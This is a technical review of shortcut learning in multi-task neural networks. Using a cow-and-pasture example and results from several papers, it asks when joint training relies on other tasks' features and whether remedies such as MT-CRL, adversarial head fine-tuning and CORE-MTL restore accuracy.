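For two balanced labels with m = 0.9, the overlap is 0.53 bits. Suppose the encoder can hold just one bit. The bound is then 1.53 bits, although predicting both labels perfectly would take two. An encoder that records only whether the scene is a pasture reaches the bound exactly, with one bit about the scene and 0.53 bits about the cow. So when capacity is this short, using the scene to predict the cow can be the best the network can do. (Recording only the cow would give the same total.)

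But a severe shortage of capacity would lower training accuracy. A cow head that received only the scene would be right on 90% of training examples, while a single-task encoder with the same one-bit capacity could record whether a cow was present and be right on all of them. Hu and colleagues' joint networks fitted their training data about as well as the baselines did, so such a shortage can't explain their result.

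In other work, capacity does seem to matter. When Standley and colleagues replaced an encoder of about 4 million parameters with one of 16.5 million, training tasks in pairs went from lowering average performance by 1.15% to raising it by 13.54%. Both figures are relative to single-task networks that had half the computing budget. Two of the five tasks accounted for most of the gain, and the task of estimating which way surfaces face still did about 4% worse in a pair.

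Khan's own experiments keep a language model's original parameters fixed and train small add-ons called adapters. An adapter's rank limits how much it can change the model, and Khan treats rank as a rough measure of capacity. The main test had twelve tasks, each to detect one emotion in a text. The scores below are averages on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Total rank | One adapter shared by all tasks | Separate adapters for groups of similar tasks |
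| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

Grouping the tasks helped a lot at the same total rank, but the gain was much smaller on eight varied language tasks (0.723 against 0.712 at rank 8).

These results support limited sharing, but they are hard to reconcile with a simple capacity explanation. Quadrupling the shared adapter's rank didn't improve its score, and the groups did better with a total rank of 8 than the shared adapter did with 32. Khan expects a shared adapter to plateau early when its tasks have little in common. Poor optimisation could produce the same plateau, and the theory deliberately leaves out how training proceeds.

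Khan also connects label correlation to gradient conflict. In a linear model with Gaussian inputs, two tasks' gradients at the start of training point in similar directions if their labels are positively correlated and in opposing directions if the correlation is negative, provided the gradients are rescaled to allow for correlations within the input. With m = 0.9, the gradients would therefore not conflict, and PCGrad would leave them unchanged even though the incentive to use a shortcut is strong, so a lack of gradient conflict doesn't show that a joint network is free of shortcuts.

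### Noisy gradients and the path of training

Training usually estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so some apparent conflict between tasks may be noise. In *Towards Calibrated Gradient-based Multi-Task Learning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on the two Cityscapes tasks with a method called FairGrad and found that the tasks' gradients conflicted less often as the batches grew. Larger batches also gave better results with three methods on NYU-v2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks, despite fewer training steps.

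Large batches need much memory, so Cao and colleagues developed VarGrad, which steadies each task's gradient before combining it with the others. It adds to each gradient a multiple of that gradient's change since the previous step, then takes a running average. On Cityscapes, the joint network's results were on average 22.60% worse than those of single-task networks when the losses were added up, 5.18% worse with FairGrad alone, and 2.60% worse with FairGrad and VarGrad. On NYU-v2, the network with VarGrad was on average 5.85% better than the single-task networks.

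This is good evidence that the way a network trains affects how it performs on new data, possibly without changing the final training loss. Cao and colleagues report that VarGrad and an earlier method, MoCo, ended with similar losses on Cityscapes, but MoCo's results were 9.90% worse than the single-task networks'. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the VarGrad figure is for VarGrad combined with FairGrad.

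A small calculation shows how training can lead to different solutions that fit the data equally well. Suppose the cow and pasture labels always agree in training, and that the labels and features are coded as +1 or −1. A linear cow head starts with zero weights and minimises its squared error by gradient descent. It receives the outline at full strength and the grass at some other strength, which depends on the encoder.

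| Strength of grass | Outline's share of the output | Grass's share of the output | Training error | Output for a cow on a beach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.8 (cow) |
| Three times | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 (no cow) |

Both heads fit the training data perfectly. They differ because gradient descent changes the weight on a stronger feature faster and stops once the error is gone. If training the scene head makes grass stronger in the representation, joint training could lead the cow head to rely on grass without any sign of difficulty in the training loss. Optimisation would then be the reason the network learned the shortcut.

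The same thing can happen temporarily when the correlation is imperfect. At m = 0.99, with grass at three times the strength, the head first reaches almost the same weights as in the second row and a training accuracy of 99%. Further training would slowly shift the weight to the outline, but only because the outline is always right in this example.

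## On real datasets, when does joint training lose to single-task training?

Hu and colleagues built their synthetic datasets so that the correlation between tasks' labels changed from training to test. That correlation doesn't necessarily change when a test set comes from a new place, and joint training beats single-task training on several such test sets. Joint training loses on a test set that researchers rebalanced to break the link between two tasks' labels. Shortcut learning would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the studies.

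### New buildings, cities and scenes

Hu and colleagues also compared joint and single-task training on three real-image datasets: Taskonomy (photographs taken inside many buildings, with eight tasks), Cityscapes (street scenes) and NYU-v2 (indoor scenes). The test images came from buildings, cities or scenes that were absent from the training data. The single-task networks did worse than the plain joint network on all three datasets, by an average of 2.5% on Taskonomy, 2.4% on Cityscapes and 12.2% on NYU-v2. In these datasets, a change of place was therefore not enough for multi-task shortcuts to make joint training lose.

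The results vary between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Taskonomy, joint training did better on only five of the eight tasks. On NYU-v2, most of the gap comes from one task, labelling each pixel by object type. NYU-v2 has just 1,449 images, and a second set of labels probably helps most with so little data.

The fourth real dataset was MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The summary table gives single-task training a 0.2% advantage, but the detailed results show it had a slightly higher error than joint training (0.894 versus 0.892). The summary may have recorded this 0.2% increase in error as a gain. The difference is within the error bars, so MovieLens is best treated as a tie.

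These results are good evidence that joint training doesn't generally do worse after a shift. They are weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the comparison measures only the net effect of joint training. If the extra labels raise a network's accuracy by 5 points and shortcuts lower it by 2, the jointly trained network is still 3 points more accurate.

A new place may also leave the label correlation almost unchanged. Refrigerators go with kitchens in most buildings, and cars go with roads in every city. In the cow example, grass predicts cows better than the outline does as long as m stays above about 0.83. A network that learned to follow grass at m = 0.9 would therefore still do well in a new place where m was 0.85. A change in how things look can even make another task's features more useful. If the cows in the new place also looked unfamiliar, so that the outline was right only 70%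 of the time instead of 80%, grass would be the better clue as long as m stayed above about 0.72.

Networks trained on Taskonomy seem to depend on how labels combine, because Makino and colleagues' adjustment made them more robust to a change in the mix of labels. But the adjustment also helped networks trained separately, so joint training may not be the source of the dependence.

### Breaking the link between the labels

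Chai and colleagues built several test sets specifically to remove correlations between tasks:

- **MetaShift** is a collection of natural photographs. One task is to name the animal, from ten classes, and the other is to classify the scene. In training, whether the animal is a cat or a dog is correlated with whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. In the test set, every combination of animal and scene is equally common.
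- **CelebA** is the collection of celebrity faces. The four tasks are to predict gender, smiling, age and attractiveness, and the test set is spread evenly over the combinations of labels.
- **Cityscapes and NYU-v2** each have two tasks, labelling objects and estimating depth (distance from the camera). In training, foreground objects tend to be close to the camera. In the test set, objects are spread evenly across depths.

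For Taskonomy they kept Hu and colleagues' approach, with 48 buildings for training and six others for testing.

MetaShift is the closest of these to the cow example, because one task labels an animal and the other labels its surroundings. CelebA extends the idea to four tasks, each with a yes-or-no label. If all 16 combinations of labels are equally common in the test set, any two labels agree half the time, so a network would gain nothing there by using age as a clue to attractiveness.

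On the rebalanced Cityscapes test set, single-task networks beat the plain joint network on both tasks.

| Study | Dataset | What changes in the test set | Single-task result relative to joint training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | Taskonomy | Different buildings | 2.5% worse |
| Hu and colleagues | Cityscapes | Different cities | 2.4% worse |
| Hu and colleagues | NYU-v2 | Different scenes | 12.2% worse |
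| Chai and colleagues | Cityscapes, object labels | Objects spread evenly across depths | 2.1% better |
| Chai and colleagues | Cityscapes, depth | Objects spread evenly across depths | 2.6% better |

On the same collection of street scenes, joint training did better than single-task training when the test images came from other cities, and worse when object type was no longer correlated with depth. This suggests that the kind of shift matters more than whether there is one. A joint network may have learned that cars are usually near the camera, which helps in any ordinary city but misleads it on the rebalanced images.

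The contrast can't prove this, because the papers differ in more than their test sets. Hu and colleagues' joint network was a mixture of experts, whereas Chai and colleagues describe a single encoder with a head for each task on most of their datasets, which makes it harder to keep each task's predictions from depending on features learned for the others. The papers may also differ in how well they tuned each network, and the gaps on Cityscapes are only two or three per cent.

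Cao and colleagues studied noisy gradients rather than rebalanced test sets, and their plain joint network also lost to single-task networks on Cityscapes, by a much wider margin. Joint training can therefore lose badly on this dataset for reasons unrelated to object type and depth. To attribute the reversal to the shift, someone would have to test the same joint and single-task networks on both kinds of test set.

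Rebalancing can also change how difficult the test images are. A distant car covers few pixels, so a test set with more distant cars is harder for any network. Even on the same images, the two networks may lose different amounts of accuracy.

It is also debatable whether using object type to judge depth is a shortcut. In real streets, cars are usually closer than the buildings behind them, and the sky is always farther away than either. This relation holds in every city, so it is stable for practical purposes, and only the rebalanced test set breaks it. Under the causal definition, the answer depends on whether that test set is one of the datasets across which the relation must hold. The case for a shortcut is stronger in MetaShift, since another collection could easily have more dogs indoors.

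### Can an extra task weaken a shortcut?

If an extra task needs the causal feature, joint training could strengthen that feature instead of a misleading one. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens when the extra task is to reconstruct the input. They took networks already trained on large collections of images or text and trained them further on a main task. In the joint version, the networks also learned to fill in hidden parts of the same images or texts.

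One main task was to tell land birds from water birds in Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds placed on land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat. The other was to detect toxic comments in a small subset of CivilComments, where toxicity is correlated with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. The measure was worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and correlated attribute.

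Plain joint training left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 80.1%. On the CivilComments subset, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to 58.3%, while average accuracy stayed at 83.9%. The standard deviations were about 6 points over five runs, so the gain is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. When Kulkarni and colleagues chose the settings using group labels in the validation data, the gain shrank to 1.1 points. Plain joint training did no clear harm on either dataset and may have helped on CivilComments.

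To reconstruct a photograph, the encoder has to keep the background as well as the bird, yet worst-group accuracy did not drop. This suggests that keeping the background in the encoder is not enough to make the bird head rely on it.

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest a reason why reconstruction might favour the causal feature. In their simplified model, the main label and the misleading attribute are each +1 or −1. Each has a feature that varies around it. A classifier prefers the feature that varies less around its label, because that feature is a cleaner clue. Reconstruction favours the feature that varies more, because there is more to recover. If a feature has mean +μ or −μ, each half the time, and variance σ² around that mean, and noise of variance σ_noise² covers it, the best weight for recovering the original value is

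(σ² + μ²) / (σ² + μ² + σ_noise²).

In the synthetic data, μ and the noise variance were both 1. The causal feature had a variance of 0.6 and the misleading feature had a variance of 0.1, which gives weights of 0.62 and 0.52, respectively. The extra task therefore slightly favours the causal feature, while the classifier would prefer the misleading one.

This preference depends on the two features being about the same size. If the misleading feature's mean were 2 instead of 1, its weight would be 0.80 and reconstruction would favour it. In many photographs the background covers more of the image than the animal does, so reconstruction may not favour the animal.

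Kulkarni and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 synthetic points. The misleading attribute matched the label in 900 of them, a label correlation of 0.9. The network was linear, with a shared layer that scaled each feature and a separate head for each task. They set the total size of the shared layer's weights to either 0.1 or 10.

| Total weight in the shared layer | Worst-group accuracy, main task only | Worst-group accuracy, with reconstruction |
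| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 64.15% | 94.02% |
| 10 | 48.30% | 0% |

When the network had little weight to divide between the features, it could not rely on both, and the reconstruction task made it favor the causal one. When it had plenty of weight, it could keep both features for reconstruction and still use the misleading one for the main task. Kulkarni and colleagues' explanation accounts for the lack of improvement in the second row, but accounts less clearly for the drop from 48.30% to zero. Adding a task to the same small network either nearly removed the shortcut or made the network rely on it completely.

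Here the causal feature helps the extra task more than the misleading feature does, so a shortage of capacity makes the network drop the misleading feature. Khan's bound suggested the opposite effect for the cow and scene tasks, where a severe shortage could favour the scene.

Pretraining seems to matter as well. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks that started from random weights, using reconstruction as the extra task and a penalty that limited the shared representation. On Waterbirds, joint training had lower worst-group accuracy than single-task training (1.65% versus 4.5%) but higher average accuracy (67.0% versus 65.1%). On the CivilComments subset, worst-group accuracy was almost the same for both methods. Kulkarni and colleagues argue that a network can't learn to reconstruct images well from only 4,795 training photographs, so the extra task can't help it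 learn the right features.

None of these extra tasks required the network to predict the background. A closer test of the multi-task shortcut would add a head to the Waterbirds network that predicts whether the background is land or water, since those labels are correlated with the bird labels. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that expecting every extra task to help would be naive, and background prediction is a natural candidate for one that doesn't.

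### Rare counterexamples

A network can also learn to resist a shortcut from the few training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that joint training helps language models make better use of these examples.

They studied inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In the training data for both tasks, the answer is usually "yes" for pairs that share most of their words. But the answer is "no" for "The judge who thanked the lawyer left" and "The lawyer left", and for "Is Paris bigger than Rome?" and "Is Rome bigger than Paris?". The test sets HANS, for inference, and PAWS, for paraphrase detection, consist of difficult pairs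 like these.

Tu and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models already pretrained on large amounts of text. RoBERTa's pretraining used about ten times as much text as BERT's. For joint training, they added datasets for the other task and further inference data. They excluded each task's own difficult collection from its training data.

| Test set | BERT, single-task | BERT, joint | RoBERTa, single-task | RoBERTa, joint |
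| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary inference pairs | 84.5% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 86.4% |
| HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary question pairs | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| PAWS, from Quora questions | 36.1% | 45.9% | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| PAWS, from Wikipedia | 46.9% | 52.0% | 49.6% | 57.7% |

On natural language inference, joint training slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs and raised it on HANS, a set of pairs that break the shortcut. Hu and colleagues found the reverse on their synthetic data. Neither RoBERTa nor a larger version of it improved on HANS. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's pretraining already lets it learn enough from the rare counterexamples in the inference data. On paraphrase detection, joint training raised the accuracy of both BERT and RoBERTa on the difficult pairs by 5 to 10 points.

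BERT's gain on HANS is less certain than Tu and colleagues' significance test suggests. They give the standard deviation of the single-task result as 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another. The 3.4 figure fits their separate results for three kinds of HANS sentence much better. Using it, the gain is about three standard errors, so it is probably still real.

To find the source of the improvement, they removed training examples. Among the 364,000 question pairs for paraphrase detection, 228 had the same words but different meanings. Without them, the joint BERT model's accuracy on PAWS from Quora questions fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the single-task model's 36.1%. Removing 228 random pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing the 727 comparable counterexamples from the main inference dataset, the extra data here, also lowered it to 44.3%, about the same as removing random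 inference pairs.

Most of the gain therefore depended on fewer than one in a thousand of the target task's own examples. Joint training helped the network learn more from these examples but couldn't replace them. The extra datasets that researchers had designed to break shortcuts weren't much more useful than the ordinary ones. For BERT on inference, leaving out the ordinary question pairs lowered its HANS score by 5.0 points, while leaving out PAWS lowered it by 3.6.

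A lack of counterexamples may partly explain why joint training did worse on Multi-MNIST, where the training data contain none of the test set's digit pairs. Most real datasets contain a few counterexamples, such as images of cows on beaches.

Tu and colleagues' shortcut also differs from the one in the cow example. Each of their sentence pairs has a label for only one task, so there is no label correlation between tasks, and a single-task network already learns to rely on word overlap. They show that joint training can weaken a shortcut that already exists within a task, but they don't test whether one task's labels can create a shortcut for another.

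Related tasks often share a misleading clue. Bao (2022) gives the example of telling camels from cows, where a desert or grass background suggests the answer, and notes that the same bias can appear when telling sheep from antelopes. Joint training on such tasks might strengthen the clue, since every head benefits from it, but a shared clue isn't enough to make joint training harmful when the data contain exceptions and the tasks also share useful features. Joint training on inference and paraphrase detection, which share word overlap as a misleading clue, reduced BERT's reliance on it.

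### When the shortcut is the source of the data

A network trained on data from many sources may learn to recognise the source. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding another hospital's data can make a medical imaging model worse, even when the added data make the training set more similar to the test set. They trace the harm to image artefacts specific to each hospital, which let the model use the hospital as a clue to the disease.

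Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 800 with pneumonia. Each hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark on its images. Within one hospital's data, the mark is the same on every image, so it can't help with the diagnosis. In the pooled data, a model can use the mark to label every hospital B image as pneumonia and every hospital A image as pneumonia-free, and it will be right 85% of the time without using the lungs. If hospital B later starts scanning mostly healthy people, this rule will mislabel most of its new images.

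Balancing the data can remove the correlation, but Compton and colleagues find that it doesn't always improve the model. One reason may be that balancing can discard too many useful examples. In the hospital example, lowering hospital B's pneumonia rate to 10% while keeping its 200 healthy images would mean discarding all but 22 of its 800 pneumonia images, so the model would lose most of its examples of the disease.

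The shared-encoder explanation for the cow network's reliance on grass doesn't apply here, because both hospitals' images are used for the same task and no second task requires detecting the scanner's mark. The relevant comparison is between training on pooled data and training on one hospital's data.

In robotics, one network often learns many tasks from many datasets, so the source of the data can become a clue to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) studies networks that control robots by imitating demonstrations from large pooled datasets. It finds that shortcuts arise when each sub-dataset has little variety and differs greatly from the others, and that these shortcuts limit how well the robots handle new situations.

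Suppose one laboratory films its robot from the left, and 90% of its recordings show the robot picking up cups. Another films from the right, and 90% of its recordings show the robot opening drawers. The camera angle then predicts the correct action 90% of the time. A network could learn to open the drawer whenever the camera is on the right, even when the instruction is to pick up the cup. If both laboratories recorded the two tasks equally often, the angle would not predict the action, even though the laboratories still used different angles. The same would be true if each laboratory filmed every task equally often from both sides.

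Pooled data can also produce the multi-task shortcut, as the farming magazine and the travel brochure did in the cow example. But a network trained on those photographs could recognise the magazine by its paper or printing rather than by the grass. Reprinting every photograph on the same paper would reveal that reliance, but swapping grass for sand wouldn't.

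## Does removing the reliance restore test accuracy?

If joint networks lose test accuracy because they rely on other tasks' features, removing this reliance should restore accuracy to at least the single-task level. Some methods raise accuracy that far, but they could do so for other reasons, and researchers have seldom measured whether the reliance decreased.

### Separate modules and a penalty on unstable features

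Hu and colleagues designed MT-CRL (multi-task causal representation learning) to give each task only the features that are causal for it. MT-CRL replaces the single shared encoder with several encoders, called modules, and penalizes correlation between their outputs to encourage them to carry different information. Ideally, one module would carry the cow's outline and another the grass.

A matrix of weights sets how much each task head receives from each module. Another penalty pushes most of these weights towards zero, so each head uses only a few modules.

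This doesn't yet determine which module the cow head keeps. At m = 0.9 grass is the better clue to cows, so a head limited to one module would do best in training by keeping the grass module. Hu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that uses the same gradient comparison they used to look for shortcuts in MovieLens. For each task, they penalise the difference between the training and validation gradients of the loss with respect to the task's module weights. This pushes the cow head away from grass if grass helps in training but hurts on the validation data.

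A linear cow predictor shows how this can work. As before, the outline matches the cow label 80% of the time, grass matches the scene label 95% of the time, and m is 0.9 in training. Features and labels are +1 or −1. The predictor minimises its mean squared error plus the squared differences between the two sets of gradients. Its best weights depend on m in the validation data:

| m in the validation data | Weight on outline | Weight on grass | Training accuracy | Test accuracy at m = 0.1 |
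| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.16 | 80% | 80% |

When the validation data keep the training correlation, the gradients always match and the penalty has no effect. The penalty's strength grows with the square of the change in m, so a drop of 0.05 has 1/64 of the effect of a drop of 0.4. The method therefore needs validation data in which the label correlation has clearly changed, as in Multi-MNIST, where none of the validation pairs appear in training. Chai and colleagues similarly criticize methods that aim for consistent performance across unknown shifts, because they consider these methods sensitive to how researchers construct the shifts.

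When labels correlate, penalizing correlation between modules can also mix the features it is supposed to separate. At m = 0.9, the outline and the grass have a correlation of 0.43, so two modules that each held exactly one of them would incur the penalty. If one module held the grass, the other could avoid the penalty by holding the outline minus 0.43 times the grass, which is no longer a purely causal feature for the cow task. A mild penalty allows some correlation to remain, but a strict one could cause this mixing.

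### How much of the gain comes from removing shortcuts?

MT-CRL raised accuracy on Multi-MNIST from 0.846 to 0.915, cutting the joint network's errors by 45%. The single-task networks had reached 0.874, so MT-CRL more than restored the accuracy lost to joint training. Across Multi-MNIST, MovieLens, Taskonomy, Cityscapes and NYU-v2, Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 5.5% over plain joint training. They also tested PCGrad, which changes the tasks' gradients when they conflict, and a version of MT-CRL without the penalty on gradient differences.

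| Method | Average gain over plain joint training |
| --- | --- |
| MT-CRL | 5.5% |
| PCGrad | 3.5% |
| MT-CRL without the penalty on gradient differences | 3.0% |

The penalty is the part of MT-CRL that targets features whose usefulness changes between datasets, and it nearly doubles the average gain. This is the best evidence in these results for the shortcut explanation.

However, the penalty also lets the validation data influence training. On Multi-MNIST, the validation set adds 20 digit pairs to the 60 in the training set, so a network that learns from both, even indirectly, has information about 80 pairs. Training a plain joint network on both sets would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra pairs alone.

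Joint training lowered test accuracy on Multi-MNIST by 2.8 points relative to the baseline, but MT-CRL raised it by 6.9, more than reversing that loss would explain. Sharing features between the two digit tasks may be useful once the shortcut is gone. Alternatively, MT-CRL may reduce a reliance that the single-task networks also have, since about 26% of their sensitivity fell on the wrong digit. Giving a single-task network the same modules and penalty would help separate these explanations. If its accuracy also rose to about 0.915, MT-CRL would be correcting a general weakness rather than one that joint training causes.

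MT-CRL also helped on real datasets where plain joint training already beat single-task training, so a gain from MT-CRL is not evidence that joint training did net harm. Shortcuts may still have been present in those cases.

PCGrad's result makes MT-CRL's gain even harder to interpret. PCGrad cannot distinguish causal features from shortcuts, yet its average gain was almost two thirds of MT-CRL's. It may have helped by reducing interference or, as Kurin and colleagues suggested for such methods, by making the network fit the training data less closely. Either effect could also explain some of MT-CRL's gain, especially the 3.0% that remained without the penalty on gradient differences.

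A spurious ratio measured after the remedy would be more direct evidence. Hu and colleagues report ratios for the plain joint network (0.328 on Multi-MNIST) and the single-task networks (0.261), but none for MT-CRL. Their case studies use saliency maps, which show what the network responds to but don't give a comparable number. The case for the explanation would be much stronger if the ratio had fallen below 0.261 while accuracy rose, but if it had stayed at 0.328, the gain would probably have had another source.

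### Retraining only the task heads

Hu and colleagues' method changes the encoder and the heads together, but Chai and colleagues keep the jointly trained encoder and fine-tune only the heads. They use their resampling measure to decide which other tasks are spurious for a given task, then train that task's head adversarially to disregard information about those tasks. In a common form of adversarial training, an extra predictor is trained to recover the unwanted information while the network is trained to make that predictor fail.

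Chai and colleagues compared their method with single-task training and MT-CRL on the Cityscapes test set in which objects are spread evenly across depths. The figures are improvements over plain joint training.

| Method | Labelling objects | Estimating depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-task networks | +2.1% | +2.6% |
| MT-CRL | +4.2% | +2.3% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning of the heads | +6.4% | +5.2% |

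This comes closer to testing whether accuracy is restored than most of Hu and colleagues' comparisons do, because the plain joint network did worse than the single-task networks on both tasks. MT-CRL did better than the single-task networks on objects and about as well on depth, while fine-tuning the heads did better on both. Two other remedies in the same comparison gained between 2.6% and 4.6%, so quite different methods can make up a deficit of this size.

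The improvement after fine-tuning also suggests that the encoder already carried enough information for both tasks and that the heads were using it badly, as the shortcut explanation predicts. If the encoder had failed to extract the features a task needs, because it lacked capacity or because interference had left it under-trained, changing the heads couldn't have supplied them.

Extra training of the heads might have helped even without the adversarial part, though. A useful control would fine-tune the heads for the same number of steps on the same data with the ordinary loss. The gains are also small and have no error bars, so the same pattern on several datasets would be stronger evidence.

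A head can't ignore another task completely when the two tasks' labels correlate. At m = 0.9, someone who knew only the correct cow labels could guess the scene with 90% accuracy. On such data, a cow head whose output contained no information about the scene could contain none about cows either. Adversarial training must therefore leave some scene information in the cow head, or the researchers must first rebalance the data so that the two labels no longer correlate.

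### Correcting the answers after training

Generative multitask learning, the method of Makino and colleagues, leaves the whole trained network unchanged and adjusts only its answers. Ordinarily, each task head chooses the label it finds most probable. Makino and colleagues instead choose the pair of labels y and y′ that gives the highest value of

log p(y | x) + log p(y′ | x) − α log p(y, y′),

where x is the image and p(y, y′) is the pair's share of the training data. The last term takes away the advantage that a pair gets from being common in training. The number α controls how much of that advantage to remove, from none at α = 0 to all of it at α = 1.

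The rule follows from their assumption about the confounder. A confounder such as the season changes how often two labels occur together, but not what an image with those labels looks like. So p(y, y′) can differ between datasets while p(x | y, y′) stays the same. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | y, y′) = log p(y, y′ | x) + log p(x) − log p(y, y′).

The term log p(x) is the same for every pair of labels, so it doesn't affect which pair has the highest value. Makino and colleagues then replace p(y, y′ | x) with the product of the two heads' probabilities. This product is only an approximation when the labels depend on each other, but it lets them use already-trained networks.

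Suppose a photograph shows a clearly outlined cow on a beach with no grass. The best predictors for m = 0.9 give a 39% chance of a cow and a 13% chance of a pasture. The table compares the four pairs of labels.

| Pair of labels | Product of the heads' probabilities | Share of training photographs | Product divided by share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cow, pasture | 0.051 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Cow, beach | 0.343 | 0.05 | 6.86 |
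| No cow, pasture | 0.079 | 0.05 | 1.58 |
| No cow, beach | 0.527 | 0.45 | 1.17 |

With α = 0, the rule picks the pair with the largest product and predicts a beach without a cow. With α = 1, it picks the pair with the largest value in the last column and correctly predicts a cow on a beach. In this example, any α above about 0.2 gives the correct answer.

The network's output probabilities and spurious ratio still depend on grass exactly as much as they did before. Accuracy can therefore recover after a shift without any change in the features the network uses. This is another reason to measure reliance separately from accuracy.

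Makino and colleagues tested the rule on 8,035 photographs of people, with labels such as hat and glasses, and on a part of Taskonomy where the tasks were to name an object and a scene. They simulated changes in the mix of labels by giving some test images more weight than others. The best value of α was higher when the change was larger, and its correlation with the similarity of the training and test label mixes was −0.847.

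For each range of shifts, they reported the result at the α that gave the highest accuracy on the shifted data. Ordinary prediction is the case α = 0, so this choice can make the rule look better than ordinary prediction but not worse. The link between the best α and the size of the shift is therefore more informative than the gains in accuracy. It suggests that the networks' answers depended on how the labels were mixed in training, whether or not the tasks shared an encoder.

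### Keeping nuisance features away from the heads

CORE-MTL (Wu et al., ICML 2026) splits the encoder's output into two streams. The semantic stream is meant to carry what the tasks need, such as the shapes of objects, and the residual stream everything else, such as lighting and texture. The task heads receive only the semantic stream.

Three further parts of the training encourage the network to divide the information in this way:

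- A decoder reconstructs the image from both streams, so the residual stream has to hold whatever the semantic stream leaves out. For street and indoor scenes, the decoder uses a simple model of how light falls on surfaces. It takes the direction of each surface from the semantic stream, and the colours and lighting from the residual stream.
- A penalty discourages linear dependence between the two streams.
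- The decoder also combines one image's semantic stream with another's residual stream. The encoder processes the resulting image, and the heads must still give the first image's labels.

Wu and colleagues argue that balancing gradients can't do the same job. Their theorem concerns an encoder that mixes causal (semantic) factors with nuisance factors, where an angle ψ measures the amount of mixing. If ψ isn't zero, they state that some shift makes the expected loss on the shifted data, E_T, exceed the expected loss on the training distribution, E_S, by at least

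E_T − E_S ≥ c · sin²ψ · ‖Σ_T − Σ_S‖.

Here Σ_S and Σ_T are covariance matrices that describe how much the nuisance factors vary before and after the shift, and c is a positive constant.

The proof uses one causal factor z_s with variance 1 and one nuisance factor z_r with variance σ_S². The label is w·z_s plus noise. The head receives only the mixture

h = cos ψ · z_s + sin ψ · z_r

and multiplies it by a number β. The β with the lowest squared error in training is

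β = w·cos ψ / (cos²ψ + sin²ψ · σ_S²).

If the variance of the nuisance factor then changes to σ_T², the expected error changes by β² · sin²ψ · (σ_T² − σ_S²).

For instance, let w = 1, σ_S² = 1 and ψ = 30°. Then β is 0.87, and the error excluding noise is 0.25. If the nuisance variance rises from 1 to 4, the error rises to 0.81. Adjusting β during training to prevent this would have raised the training error, because the head can't separate the part of h that comes from the nuisance factor from the rest.

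The algebra is correct for this case, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem states. Wu and colleagues define the mixing as a rotation of all the factors, which loses no information. A linear head that received both rotated numbers could undo the rotation and recover z_s exactly, and its error wouldn't change with the nuisance variance. The proof gives the head only one of the two numbers, so the head can't do this. The result therefore applies when the representation has lost the information needed to separate the factors, not whenever it mixes them. The bound also doesn't apply to every shift, because the error falls if the nuisance variance goes down.

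The proof also isn't specific to joint training. It involves only one task, and no step depends on how gradients from different tasks combine, so a single-task network with the same mixed representation would have the same problem.

It also describes a different shortcut from the one in the cow example. Wu and colleagues assume that the nuisance factors are independent of the causal ones, and they exclude changes in the distribution of labels. Under that assumption, the nuisance factor carries no information about the label and only adds noise. Grass is harmful because it helps the cow head predict the label in training, but its relationship to the label changes after the shift.

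CORE-MTL has a similar limit. All the heads share one semantic stream, and grass belongs in it because the scene head needs it, so the cow head can use the grass too. Swapping the residual streams of two photographs wouldn't move the grass, because it is in the semantic stream. The method can hide features that no task needs, but it has no mechanism for hiding one task's causal features from another task's head. MT-CRL is meant to do this by giving each task its own weights on the modules.

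### How well does the two-stream network hold up after a shift?

Wu and colleagues report good results on ordinary test data. On Cityscapes, the segmentation score (the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1) rose from 0.696 with plain joint training to 0.723 with their method. The relative error in depth fell from 44.0 to 19.6, although the absolute error hardly changed. Plain joint training had already beaten the single-task network's segmentation score of 0.687, so there was no lost accuracy to restore on that task.

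They tested for shifts in several ways. One network learned from scenes in the video game GTA5 and then labelled real streets. Another learned from Cityscapes images in which Wu and colleagues had painted each type of object in its own colour, and its test images used the same colours for different objects. The comparisons with plain joint training are mixed:

| Test | Plain joint training | CORE-MTL |
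| --- | --- | --- |
| GTA5 scenes, segmentation | 0.661 | 0.650 |
| Real streets after training on GTA5, segmentation | 0.541 | 0.544 |
| Real streets after training on GTA5, absolute depth error | 0.135 | 0.098 |
| Painted streets, original colours, segmentation | 0.781 | 0.830 |
| Painted streets, exchanged colours, segmentation | 0.336 | 0.374 |

Depth estimates on real streets clearly improved, but segmentation did not, and its gap between game scenes and real streets narrowed mostly because its score on the game scenes fell.

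On the painted streets, CORE-MTL was the most accurate method in the test, and it scored higher than the plain network both before and after the colour swap. But its score dropped by 0.456, slightly more than the plain network's 0.446. A network that had stopped using colour to recognise objects would have lost very little, so CORE-MTL evidently still depended heavily on the shortcut.

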